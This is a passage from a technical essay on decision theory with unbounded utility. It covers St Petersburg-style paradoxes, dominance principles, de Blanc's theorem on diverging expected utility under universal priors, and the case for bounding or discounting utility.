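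### Gains and losses without limit

Someone could also reject Christiano's dominance principle by treating all infinitely valuable gambles as equal, so that improving every part of a gamble needn't improve the whole. His second result uses a weaker principle: if every part of a gamble is worse than some fixed outcome, then the whole gamble is worse than that outcome, and likewise for "better". But it adds the assumption that there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, as well as how good.

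A gamble has payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81, … with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, …. Each payoff is twice as likely as the next but a third of its size. We can pair the first payoff with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. A player who lands in the first pair gets 1 with probability 2/3 and −3 with probability 1/3, which has an expected value of −1/3. The next pair, 9 and −27, has an expected value of −3. Every pair is worse than receiving nothing, so the whole gamble is too.

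If we instead leave the payoff of 1 on its own and start pairing from −3, the pair of −3 and 9 is worth 1, the pair of −27 and 81 is worth 9, and every later pair is also positive. Every part is now better than receiving nothing, so the whole gamble is too. This contradicts the first conclusion, even though we have changed only how the payoffs are grouped and not their order.

Christiano's follow-up weakens the dominance principles further. They now require only that one prospect be "at least as good" as another, so an agent may treat close cases as ties. When prizes are unbounded only upwards, he still derives a contradiction by adding transitivity and a principle he calls intermediate mixtures. Under this principle, a gamble between a better and a worse prospect is strictly better than the worse one and strictly worse than the better one. This rules out treating a one-half chance of playing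 the St Petersburg game as equal to playing it for certain.

When gains and losses are both unbounded, he needs transitivity but not intermediate mixtures. Suppose we change the payoffs above to 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, … and keep the probabilities. If we pair the payoffs starting from the first, every pair is worth 0. If we leave the first payoff unpaired and start from the second, that payoff and every pair are worth 1. The gamble is therefore no better than 0 and no worse than 1.

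One option is to let utility be unbounded in only one direction, for example by allowing arbitrarily bad outcomes but not arbitrarily good ones. This avoids the contradictions in this section that require both, but the first result still applies with good and bad reversed. Christiano thinks it is easiest to give up unbounded utility. For people who can't, he suggests no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty, but he doesn't say what should replace them.

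### Two sensible steps to a sure loss

These contradictions concern which gambles are better, but Russell and Isaacs show that the same preferences also lead to bad choices. In their example, Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. She sees an advertisement offering a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game, plus \$100, in exchange for hers. The trip to the seller costs \$50. Since the two tickets offer the same odds, she would gain \$50 overall, so she sets out.

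On the doorstep she learns that the seller's ticket has won \$16. Trading would now bring her \$116, but her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she would refuse to trade even if the seller's ticket had won a trillion dollars. She goes home with her own ticket, \$50 poorer than if she had never left.

Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem. In a variation, the seller will meet Lin, tell her what *her* ticket has won, and then offer her the other ticket for hers plus \$100. Lin knows she will accept the offer whatever her ticket has won, because the other ticket will still be unplayed. Beforehand, that swap looks like a loss of \$100, so she would pay \$50 to prevent the meeting and avoid the information, even though she could attend, keep her ticket and pay nothing. For similar reasons, she may reject the advice of a friend who has exactly her values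 and knows more than she does.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if we divide the possibilities into a finite or countably infinite list of cases, each with a positive probability, and option A is at least as good as option B in every case, then A is at least as good as B overall. If A is also better in some case, it is better overall. The seller's ticket is better in every case when we divide the possibilities by what Lin's ticket wins, and Lin's is better in every case when we divide them by what the seller's ticket wins, so the principle would make each ticket better than the other.

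With finitely many cases, this is in effect Savage's sure-thing principle, a central part of orthodox decision theory. Some philosophers deny that a person's choices at different times have to fit together, and if they are right, Lin's loss doesn't show that she is irrational. Russell and Isaacs answer that this denial would equally undermine the argument for Savage's finite version. Lin had only a few plans, and none was sure to beat staying at home, so we can't excuse her on the ground that every plan open to her was worse than some other, as can happen when there are infinitely many.

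Ord replied to Christiano that many theories seem to give outlandish results for the St Petersburg game, so a strange result there is not a strong reason to rule out any particular one. He expects principles developed for finite gambles to need a narrower scope. For instance, the sure-thing principle implies that the St Petersburg game is better than itself, because the unplayed game is worth more than any result it can have. He guesses that the principle should not apply to gambles worth more than any of their results.

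That exemption covers the St Petersburg game and Christiano's first gamble. But it doesn't cover the gamble with payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27, …, because whatever finite value that gamble has, some of its results are better. Ord would also have to exempt gambles that are better than all their parts under some way of grouping the results. The exemption also doesn't settle what Lin should do on the doorstep. Christiano replied that if a mixture of gambles, each better than some outcome, can fail to be at least as good as that outcome, then the theory should no longer be called expected utility maximisation.

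We could instead keep the infinite principle and ask which preferences it allows. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) proves a representation theorem for agents who can compare all gambles with countably many outcomes and whose preferences are transitive. Such an agent satisfies the infinite principle exactly when we can assign each outcome a list of numbers between −1 and 1 so that the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of the first number, breaks ties by the expected value of the second, and so on. The list may be infinitely long and may even continue after an infinite sequence of entries.

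A list with only one entry is an ordinary bounded utility. With two entries, some outcomes can be infinitely better than others. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who gives a trip to the aquarium the list (1, 0), a trip to the park (0, 1), and staying at home (0, 0). She would give up a certain trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. But no St Petersburg game can arise for her, because neither entry can exceed 1.

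According to Russell and Isaacs, the principle allows infinite value but rules out any endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline. Under this principle, an agent can care infinitely more about today than about tomorrow, infinitely more about tomorrow than about the next day, and so on forever. But it can't care infinitely more about each day than about the day before. Russell and Isaacs find this structure surprising and say they accepted it only because the argument led to it.

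They are also unsure whether to accept the principle itself. Suppose Methuselah says that for any probability, however small, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would prefer that chance of getting them to a sure dollar. This seems perfectly reasonable. But unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar, his preferences let us construct a game like St Petersburg, which can put him in Lin's position.

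### Ranking by stochastic dominance

Tarsney avoids infinite sums by comparing options by stochastic dominance instead of expected value. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays \$2 if a coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays \$1 if it lands heads, even though the first ticket pays less if the coin lands heads. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Tarsney also proposes that an option is permissible whenever no available option stochastically dominates it.

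Since the rule doesn't add up the outcomes, their order can't matter. It ranks the St Petersburg game above a half chance of playing it, and below the same game with an extra unit on every prize. It also ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game. It leaves the agent free to choose either the St Petersburg game or a sure 100 units. Christiano's first proof fails under this rule because the replacements in step 2 aren't required: a half chance of $X_2$ doesn't stochastically dominate a certainty of $X_1$.

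The rule helps Lin less. It doesn't rank her unplayed ticket against the \$116, because the money is more likely to be worth at least \$100 and the ticket is more likely to pay at least \$128. She may therefore trade and come out ahead, but she may also keep her ticket, so two permissible choices can still lead to her sure loss.

Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne raise another difficulty. A coin flip decides which of two tickets pays 2 units. The other pays 4, 8, 16, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Each ticket on its own is an ordinary St Petersburg game. But owning half of each pays 3, 5, 9, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which is the St Petersburg game with an extra unit added to every prize. Owning half of each is therefore better than owning either ticket, although the total payout of the two tickets is unchanged. Tarsney regards this as a harmless peculiarity of infinite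 expectations.

Ordinary choices are the more serious problem, because stochastic dominance doesn't settle many of them. For example, it doesn't require anyone to prefer an even chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 per cent chance of saving 10. Tarsney's solution includes the agent's uncertainty about everything the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the only conscious being in the universe can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years. Neither option stochastically dominates the other. Now suppose that a machine will later add or subtract a random number of years, with equal probability. The number is more than 10,000 half the time, and very large numbers are not too unlikely. The certain option then gives exactly a 50 per cent chance of a total of at least 100 years, while the gamble gives about 50.2 per cent. The gamble is also more likely to reach every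 other total, so it now stochastically dominates the certain option.

For an agent that cares about total welfare, uncertainty about the rest of the universe can have the same effect as the machine. With enough uncertainty, stochastic dominance requires nearly the same choices as expected value in ordinary cases. It also sets a minimum price that the agent must be willing to pay for the St Petersburg game, though the agent may still refuse to pay more. If one option is less likely than another to reach some level of value, a program that can calculate the probabilities will eventually find that level, but confirming that no such level exists may require checking infinitely many.

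Under this solution, whether someone may refuse a risky rescue can depend on how uncertain they are about the inhabitants of galaxies they will never affect. Tarsney defends this implication, but his argument assumes that total welfare is finite. He leaves open how to extend it to infinite worlds, because there is no agreed way to compare such worlds.

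## Expected utility under a prior over all computable worlds

If an agent has a universal prior and a computable, unbounded utility function, almost every choice it makes is a gamble with infinite expected value. This is because the prior gives every computable hypothesis about the world a positive probability, and some very short programs describe outcomes of enormous value.

### The short argument

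Suppose that we can list the possible outcomes, that a program can compute the utility of each, and that the utilities have no upper limit. For any whole number n, consider the hypothesis that the world will produce the first outcome on the list with a utility of at least n². A program for this hypothesis goes down the list, computes each utility and stops at the first one that is high enough. It needs only some fixed search code and a self-delimiting name for n, so its length is at most K(n) plus a constant. By the earlier bound on $2^{-K(n)}$, its weight is at least $c/(n(\log_2 n)^2)$ for some constant c > 0. The hypothesis therefore contributes at least

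$$n^2\cdot\frac{c}{n(\log_2 n)^2}=\frac{c\,n}{(\log_2 n)^2}$$

to the expected utility. For $n = 2^{10}$ this is 1,024c/100, or about 10c. For $n = 2^{20}$ it is 1,048,576c/400, or about 2,621c. If no outcome has negative utility, the expected utility is at least as large as every one of these contributions, so it must be infinite. If some utilities are negative, the sum still can't converge in any order, because the terms of a convergent series shrink to zero.

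We can also derive the bound on the weights without the particular code used earlier. *Infinite Shannon entropy* (2012) notes that the numbers $1/(n(\ln n)^2)$ have a finite total, so we can scale them into a computable probability distribution. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) uses the basic theory of Kolmogorov complexity to show that $2^{-K(n)}$ is at least a constant fraction of every such distribution.

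We could replace n² with $2^n$, or any other computable function, and only the constant c would change. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point informally in *Pascal's Mugging*, observing that a program's utility can grow much faster than its prior probability shrinks.

This makes the problem worse than the St Petersburg game. If we replace each prize in that game with its logarithm, the expected value falls to 2. Taking logarithms doesn't help here, because the logarithm of an unbounded computable utility is also unbounded and computable. Easwaran's weak expectation doesn't help either. It exists only if the probability of a payoff above x shrinks faster than 1/x, but here the probability of a utility of at least n² is far greater than 1/n² when n is large.

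### De Blanc's theorem

The short argument relies on a particular formula for the weights. The theorem that de Blanc proved in 2007 covers a much wider class of priors. In his model, an environment is a function that takes the number of an act and returns the number of an outcome. The agent has tried finitely many acts and recorded the outcomes. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the record. Here, "computable" means that some program returns an outcome for every act. The agent may consider uncomputable functions as well.
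- The prior has a computable floor. This is a function $\bar p$ such that, whenever program n computes a hypothesis that fits the record, $\bar p(n)$ is positive and no greater than the probability of that hypothesis.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is never below some unbounded computable function $\bar U$ of the outcome.

Universal priors meet the second condition, although nobody can compute them exactly. With the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, a suitable lower bound is $c/(n(\log_2 n)^2)$, because if program n computes ν, then K(ν) is at most K(n) plus a constant.

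Let k be an act that the agent hasn't tried, and let B(x) be the largest output among programs 1 to x on input k, ignoring programs that never halt. If none of them halts, B(x) is 0. For example, if program 1 outputs 5, program 2 never halts, program 3 outputs 2 and program 4 outputs 90, the values of B begin 5, 5, 5, 90. The proof shows that B grows faster than any computable floor.

1. *B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.* Suppose that B exceeded some computable function f only finitely many times. By adding a large enough constant to f, we would get a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. A program can refer to its own number, so there is a program, number e, that outputs F(e) on every input. But B(e) is the largest output of the programs up to and including e, so B(e) is at least F(e). This contradicts the assumption that F is greater than B everywhere.

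2. *Turn programs into hypotheses.* For any program n, write a new program G(n) as follows. If the agent has already tried an act, G(n) returns the recorded outcome. For every other act, it runs program n on input k, gets some number m, and returns the first outcome y for which $\bar U(y)$ has a size of at least m. If program n halts on k, G(n) always finds such an outcome, because $\bar U$ is unbounded. G(n) then computes a hypothesis that fits the record.

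3. *Turn the floor into a function that B must beat.* Let q(x) be the smallest whole number that is at least x and at least $1/\bar p(G(y))$ for every y up to x whose floor $\bar p(G(y))$ is positive. A program can compute q, since it can compute both $\bar p$ and G.

4. *Compare the two.* By step 1, B(j) is greater than q(j) for infinitely many j. For each of these, let u be a program, numbered j or lower, whose output on k is B(j). Write p for the probability of the hypothesis that G(u) computes, and U for the utility of its outcome when the agent chooses k. Then

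$$|U| \ge B(j) > q(j) \ge \frac{1}{\bar p(G(u))} \ge \frac1p$$

so $p\,|U|$ is greater than 1.

5. *Check that there are infinitely many such hypotheses.* Since q(j) is at least j, the utilities in step 4 have no upper limit in size. Finitely many hypotheses could not produce them all.

The expected utility of k is therefore a series with infinitely many terms larger than 1 in absolute value, so it doesn't converge in any order. The terms of the Pasadena game shrink to zero, and their sum is finite when we add them flip by flip.

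The floor matters because a hypothesis may include code that calculates the hypothesis's lowest possible probability and then searches for an outcome with a utility greater than the reciprocal of that probability. If utility is unbounded, the search can succeed however steeply the floor falls with program number. De Blanc concludes that expected utilities under a computable utility function converge exactly when the function is bounded.

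In this model, repeating an act always gives the same outcome, so any act the agent has tried has a known, finite utility. If no utilities are negative, every untried act has infinite expected utility. The agent should then prefer any untried act to the best one it has found, and after trying it, move on to another untried act.

### Why evidence doesn't help

The agent's observations can't rule out the extravagant hypotheses, because G(n) contains a copy of the whole record. However much evidence an agent collects for ordinary physics, infinitely many programs reproduce all of it and produce something else afterwards.

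Storing the record lengthens these programs by only a fixed amount. Suppose it adds 1,000 bits to each program in the short argument. Every weight then falls by a factor of $2^{1000}$, so the contribution of hypothesis n doesn't reach c until n is about $2^{1020}$. After that, it keeps growing as before.

Updating on the evidence can even make these hypotheses more probable, because it eliminates rivals. A deterministic hypothesis that fits the record assigns it probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the hypothesis's new probability is therefore its old one divided by the total probability the agent gave the record beforehand. That total is at most 1, so the new probability is at least as high as the old one.

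### Endless interaction

A function from single acts to outcomes is a crude model of a world. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and receives a perception in every cycle, forever. The environment determines each perception from all the actions so far. A policy specifies the agent's next action after every possible history, and the utility function assigns a number to each infinite sequence of perceptions.

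A computation that halts can examine only finitely many perceptions, so the theorem uses a definition of unboundedness based on finite sequences. A utility function is *computably unbounded from above* if a program can read certain finite sequences of perceptions and return a lower bound on the utility of every possible continuation, and these bounds can be arbitrarily high. The program may run forever on other sequences.

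For example, let each perception be 0 or 1, and let the utility be the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever appears. A sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 0 has a utility of 3 whatever comes next, and every other whole number has a similar beginning. As long as the agent has seen only 1s, its utility has no upper bound, so this utility function isn't computable in de Blanc's stricter sense, which requires upper and lower bounds that close in on the utility of every sequence.

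If an agent has only finitely many possible perceptions in each cycle, every utility function that is computable in the stricter sense is bounded. If one were unbounded, we could build an endless sequence one perception at a time, always choosing a perception after which the utility still had no upper bound. No finite part of that sequence would give an upper bound on the utility, which contradicts the definition. The theorem applies to such agents only because it uses the weaker condition.

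The proof needs one new step, in which a program takes a target m and finds a finite sequence of perceptions with a guaranteed minimum of at least m. Since the calculation of this minimum may never halt on some sequences, the program runs it on all of them in parallel until one returns a large enough number. The new hypothesis produces that sequence whatever the agent does, then repeats one perception forever. The rest of the proof uses B and the floor on the prior as before.

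If utility is computably unbounded from above on the sequences that fit the record, the expected utility of every policy is +∞ or undefined. If it is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if it is both, the expected utility is undefined. Evidence can make this condition fail, because the condition covers only sequences that are still possible. In the example with 0s and 1s, the first 0 fixes the utility, so the theorem no longer applies.

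### Comparing two policies directly

The environments in the proof don't depend on the agent's actions, so every policy has the same utility in them. Even so, we can't cancel them by calculating the expected *difference* between two policies, although this works for distant galaxies that nobody can affect.

Suppose two policies choose different next actions, a and b. Some environments produce a sequence of enormous utility if the agent does a, and a fixed, modest sequence otherwise. Others do the same for b. Both kinds are as easy to describe as the environments in the proof, apart from a constant number of bits. If utility is computably unbounded from above, the advantages of a add up to infinity and so do those of b, so the expected difference is undefined.

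Ignoring long programs makes the expected utility finite, but the result can change drastically when the length limit rises slightly. Suppose that utilities are computable and we count only hypotheses whose programs have at most L bits. Let M be the largest absolute utility that any of them produces. The weights total at most 1, so the absolute value of the sum is at most M. Now take the program that produces M and add a fixed amount of code that computes a much larger number and finds an outcome with at least that much utility, available only through action a. The new program is longer by a constant that doesn't depend on L, yet its contribution can outweigh the entire earlier sum. The same construction works for action b, so we can't tell from a partial sum which action will be ahead when we include slightly longer programs.

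### An attempted counterexample

A post on the online forum LessWrong tried to refute the 2007 theorem with a simple calculation. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* considers the hypotheses

$$f_i(k)=\left(2\left(1-\frac1{2^k}\right)\right)^i$$

for i = 1, 2, 3, …, gives $f_i$ a probability of $3/4^i$, and lets the utility of an outcome be the outcome itself. The utility function is unbounded. But $f_i(k)$ is never more than $2^i$, so the expected utility of any act is at most

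$$3\left(\frac24+\frac4{16}+\frac8{64}+\dots\right)=3$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the agent in this example considers too few hypotheses. One reply changes the values of $f_4$ for every act the agent hasn't tried. The altered function is computable and fits the record exactly as well as $f_4$, so by the theorem's first assumption it must have a positive probability, but the post gives it zero. The post's author accepted this refutation.

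Someone could still insist on a narrower set of hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that this would mean giving zero probability to some hypotheses just because they are implausible, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except one. An agent that did this could never learn that one of those hypotheses was true.

A more interesting suggestion in the discussion keeps all the hypotheses but divides the usual weight of each by its utility, so that hypothesis n has a probability proportional to $2^{-n}/U(n)$. Hypothesis n then contributes at most $2^{-n}$ to the expectation, up to a constant, so the expectation converges. We can do this for all acts at once by dividing the weight of hypothesis n by 1 plus the largest utility it gives to any of the acts 1 to n.

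Such a prior exists and gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability. It breaks only the second assumption, because it has no computable floor. To find out how improbable program n is, we would have to know the utility of its output, and the program may never halt. The commenter who raised this difficulty considered the demand for a floor "weird" and thought it made the theorem easy to oversell. But the demand is natural for a prior based on description length, since we can read the length of a program without running it. An agent can escape the theorem this way only by making hypotheses less probable because of how much is at stake in them.

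### Caring about the world instead of perceptions

In the 2009 model, utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends instead of the people themselves. It isn't obvious that the result holds without this assumption. LessWrong's wiki page *Pascal's Mugging* warns that readers sometimes take the theorem to show that no agent with unbounded utility over outcomes can be consistent, which nobody had demonstrated.

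The theorem does not necessarily apply to utility functions defined on outcomes, even though perceptions are an agent's only evidence about outcomes. We can replace the utility of an outcome with its expected utility given all the perceptions, which gives a function of perceptions wherever that expectation is defined. But this function may have no computable lower bounds, which the theorem requires.

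An unfinished online note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, tries to prove divergence for utilities over worlds directly. It assumes that a program implements the universe, and that one part of the program's work is a mere workspace while the rest is real. It also assumes that each further happy life adds the same amount of utility. The hypothesis has three parts:

1. The program reproduces every observation that the agent has made so far.
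2. In the workspace, it computes a gigantic number f(m) from a short number m.
3. It then simulates one long, happy human life f(m) times.

The note uses $f(m) = m\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m$, written in a notation for repeated powers. For example, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. A program needs only about $\log_2 m$ bits, plus a constant, to specify m, so its weight shrinks roughly like 1/m, while the number of lives grows far faster than m.

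If the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows, and a much smaller f would also be enough. But the note acknowledges that the division between a workspace and a real part is a strange metaphysical claim. It suggests that we could drop the division, because computing one large number shouldn't change a universe's value by much. To avoid assuming that lives simply add up, it proposes a program that searches for worlds of provably high value and then implements them, though the search might have to simulate terrible worlds on the way. The note also leaves open whether a computer that stores the result of one life and reuses it has created any further lives.

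The theorem applies to an agent only if a program can compute lower bounds on the value the agent assigns to worlds. An agent that values total welfare and is certain that simulated lives count seems to meet this condition. If it does, hypotheses like those in the 2007 paper work for worlds as well as for perceptions. Expected utilities may still diverge for agents that don't meet the condition.

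### Utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity

An uncomputable utility function may escape the theorem. For example, de Blanc suggests setting the utility of a perception sequence to its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence forever. He remarks that this utility is unbounded but every policy has finite expected utility. The proof doesn't cover this case, because no program can certify unlimited amounts of complexity. However, whether the expected utilities are finite depends on the prior.

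It is true for the prior in his example, which lists all programs, gives the i-th a weight of $2^{-i}$, and then rescales the weights of those that compute environments. If the agent follows a computable policy in the i-th environment, a program can print the agent's perceptions given only i and a fixed amount of code. Their complexity is therefore at most about $\log_2 i + 2\log_2\log_2 i$ plus a constant. The sum of these bounds, each multiplied by $2^{-i}$, is finite.

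This prior penalises long programs far more than $2^{-K}$ does. If the list runs through all bit strings from shortest to longest, the 20-bit programs start after about a million shorter ones. Each has a weight below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, compared with $2^{-20}$ when the weight depends on length.

The remark is false under the prior $2^{-K}$. For each number n, there is an environment that presents a self-delimiting code for n and then the same perception forever. The environment and its perceptions both have complexity K(n), up to a constant. The expected utility can therefore be finite only if the sum of $K(n)2^{-K(n)}$ is finite.

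We can check that it isn't. Since K(n) is at most $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + C$ for some constant C, and $x2^{-x}$ falls as x rises above 2, replacing K(n) with this upper limit can only make the term smaller, apart from finitely many n. Hence

$$K(n)\,2^{-K(n)} \ \ge\ \frac{2^{-C}}{n\log_2 n}$$

for all large n. Between $2^j$ and $2^{j+1}$ there are $2^j$ numbers, and the values of $1/(n\log_2 n)$ for these numbers add up to at least $1/(2(j+1))$. Adding over all j gives half of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, or a similar tail of that series, which is infinite.

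Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves the stronger result that the sum still diverges if we replace the factor K(n) with any computable function of K(n) that grows without limit, provided its product with $2^{-K(n)}$ is eventually non-increasing in K(n). The logarithm of K(n), rounded down, is one example. If such a sum had a finite value d, dividing each term by d would give a semimeasure that a computation can approach from below. But $2^{-K}$ is at least a constant fraction of every such semimeasure, so the extra factor would have to be bounded.

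Some uncomputable utilities do have a finite expectation under $2^{-K}$. Let $T_n$ be the total weight of all numbers from n onwards, and let the utility of outcome n be $1/\sqrt{T_n}$. This grows without limit because $T_n$ shrinks to zero. But each term of the expectation is at most $2(\sqrt{T_n}-\sqrt{T_{n+1}})$, so the total is at most $2\sqrt{T_1}$, which is less than 2. This utility rises more slowly than any unbounded computable function that never decreases, so an agent with these preferences could never calculate how large n must be to gain another unit of utility.

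### Which assumptions can go

The theorem doesn't require the prior to be computable, and the utility function needn't be computable either if it has the right lower bounds. These are the assumptions whose removal can make a difference:

| Assumption given up | What happens to expected utility |
|---|---|
| Utility is unbounded | It always converges |
| Every computable hypothesis that fits the record has positive probability | It can converge, as in the attempted counterexample |
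| The prior has a positive computable floor | It can converge, if probability falls as the stakes rise |
| Utility has unbounded computable lower bounds | It can converge, as with $1/\sqrt{T_n}$ under $2^{-K}$ |
| Utility depends only on the outputs or perceptions in the model | It depends on how the agent values worlds |

Giving up one of the middle three assumptions doesn't guarantee convergence. The complexity utility, for instance, has no computable lower bounds of the required kind, but its expected value still diverges under $2^{-K}$. De Blanc thinks the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. According to LessWrong's wiki page, we could also treat the result as an argument against using description length to set prior probabilities.

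Changing how the agent takes expectations is not enough by itself to keep expected utility finite. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a generalised expectation for hypotheses that may stop producing output. This expectation is finite for bounded utilities but may be infinite for unbounded non-negative ones.

Choosing another universal machine doesn't make the expected utilities converge either. It changes each weight by at most a constant factor, so the floor may be lower but is still positive and computable, which is all the proof requires.

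## Bounding utility, discounting and penalising high stakes

Expected utilities under a universal prior diverge because enormous utilities are not improbable enough. We can bound utility, give less weight to utility that arrives later, or assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with higher stakes. Each can make the sums converge, but each also changes how the agent ranks finite options that were not causing the divergence.

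### A ceiling on utility

Suppose that every outcome has a utility between −M and M. The absolute value of each hypothesis's contribution to an expectation is then at most M times its probability. Since the probabilities total at most 1, these absolute values add up to at most M. The expectation therefore converges absolutely for any prior, and its value doesn't depend on the order of addition.

Hypotheses with a total probability of 0.001 can change the result by at most 0.001M, however extravagant they are. An agent that knows how much probability it has left out can therefore calculate a margin of error. With a universal prior it can't always make that margin small, because a program can approximate the weights only from below and they may total less than 1. There may also be no best act, as in the cake problem with utility c/(1 + c), but some act always comes as close as we like to the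 limit.

### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by 10 and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks excellent. After 50,000 trades the ticket promises $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in $10^{21}$, and the person dies that night.

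Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must be timid, reckless or intransitive, all of which are unattractive. Under a *timid* theory, there are cases where no increase in a prize makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning it, however strictly we define "slightly". Under a *reckless* theory, it is better to give up any sure prize for a chance, however small, of a large enough finite prize. An *intransitive* theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

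The proof starts with any sure prize. If the theory isn't timid, we can lower the probability a little and find a larger prize that more than makes up for it. Repeating this step finitely many times can take the probability from 1 to any positive number. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the original sure prize, so the theory is reckless.

The argument applies whether or not an agent maximises expected utility. For an agent that does, recklessness means that utility has no upper limit: for any chance p, some prize has more than 1/p times the utility of the sure prize. Timidity means that utility has an upper limit, as it does if x extra years have a utility of 100x/(x + 100). The first few years then add nearly 1 unit each, but the total stays below 100 however many years are added.

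| Deal | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.08 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 49.90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 90.64 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 98.61 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99.40 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 99.39 |

This agent stops at deal 5 and turns down another 900,000 years to avoid a 0.1 per cent drop in probability. If we replace both 100s in the formula with 10 billion, it stops at deal 13.

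The limit also affects more ordinary choices. With a limit of 100, a sure 100 years is worth 50 units and a 10 per cent chance of 10,000 years is worth 9.9. With a limit of 10 billion, the sure option is worth about 100 units and the gamble about 1,000. The expectations converge with either limit, so the need for convergence gives us no reason to prefer one over the other. This is Ord's main complaint about bounded utility. Someone who adopts bounded utility to deal with infinite sums can no longer hold that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others there are.

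### The price of a bound, and a defence

A timid theory has to reject some trades that look even better than the devil's. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An improved mechanism would save 10,000 lives, or 999 in the 1 per cent of cases where it failed. The next version would save 100,000, or 998 if it failed. Each improvement almost certainly multiplies the number of lives saved by ten, and at worst saves one fewer life. After 1,000 improvements, the raffle saves $10^{1003}$ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. A theory that ranks this final raffle no higher than the original must reject at least one of the improvements, or give up transitivity.

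A bound also makes local decisions depend on places that nobody here can affect. Suppose utility depends on the number of happy lives in the universe, using the same formula as before, with a limit of 10 trillion units. We are 99 per cent sure that distant galaxies contain $10^{15}$ happy lives, and otherwise they contain none. One policy adds 100 happy lives here if the galaxies are inhabited, and another adds one happy life here if they are empty.

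When $10^{15}$ lives already exist, one more is worth only about 1/10,200 of a unit, so the policy that adds 100 lives has an expected utility of 0.0097. In the emptier universe a life is worth almost a full unit, so the other policy has an expected utility of about 0.01. The agent therefore prefers a 1 per cent chance of adding one life to a 99 per cent chance of adding 100. Bounding utility can lead an agent to take long shots as well as to reject them. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which the citizens of a utopia can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records of a terrible past.

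People who accept a bound can reply that, in expected utility theory, a bounded utility function may express an aversion to risk rather than a limit on how good things can be. The trillionth happy life could then be as good as the first without being worth the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas answer that the aversion would have to be extreme. Suppose that a coin toss gives $10^{10}$ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of $10^{10}$ happy years is close enough to the bound, an agent with this utility function would refuse to raise the prize to $10^{80}$ years when doing so adds one second of misery on tails.

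A better defence of bounding utility compares these problems with those of the alternatives. Unbounded preferences conflict with dominance principles and can lead an agent like Lin into a sure loss. Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite prize to every finite prize, because some finite prize would already justify the risk and the infinite prize is better still. Christiano favours a bound and expects a very high one to give sensible advice. If something astronomically good might be achievable, the agent would do well to keep its options open, learn more and stay sane. That seems right when we are far from the bound. But wherever we set the bound, we can recreate the distant galaxies example with larger numbers.

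We could also leave utility unbounded and ignore improbable extremes. Beckstead and Thomas consider a version that sets aside the best and worst tails of every gamble, except to break ties. The remaining outcomes lie between two finite values, so their expectation is finite. But an agent following this rule would prefer a chance of creating one life to a very slightly smaller chance of creating $10^{80}$ lives when those chances are just around the probability threshold for a tail. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests that we may stop using formal decision theory when values are huge. This avoids the dilemma, but an agent would still need a way to decide when values are too large for the theory and what to do then.

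### Discounting and growth

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a reason for discounting that doesn't assume later generations matter less. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over an endless future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. In a later paper, printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he began by treating all generations equally, but reported that no utility function covering every consumption path can do this while satisfying his other postulates.

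Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate his approach with two central conditions. Trade-offs between today and tomorrow must not depend on what happens later. And if two plans start with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else forward must not change their ranking. Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the agent ranks plans by

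$$u(x_1)+\rho\,u(x_2)+\rho^2u(x_3)+\dots$$

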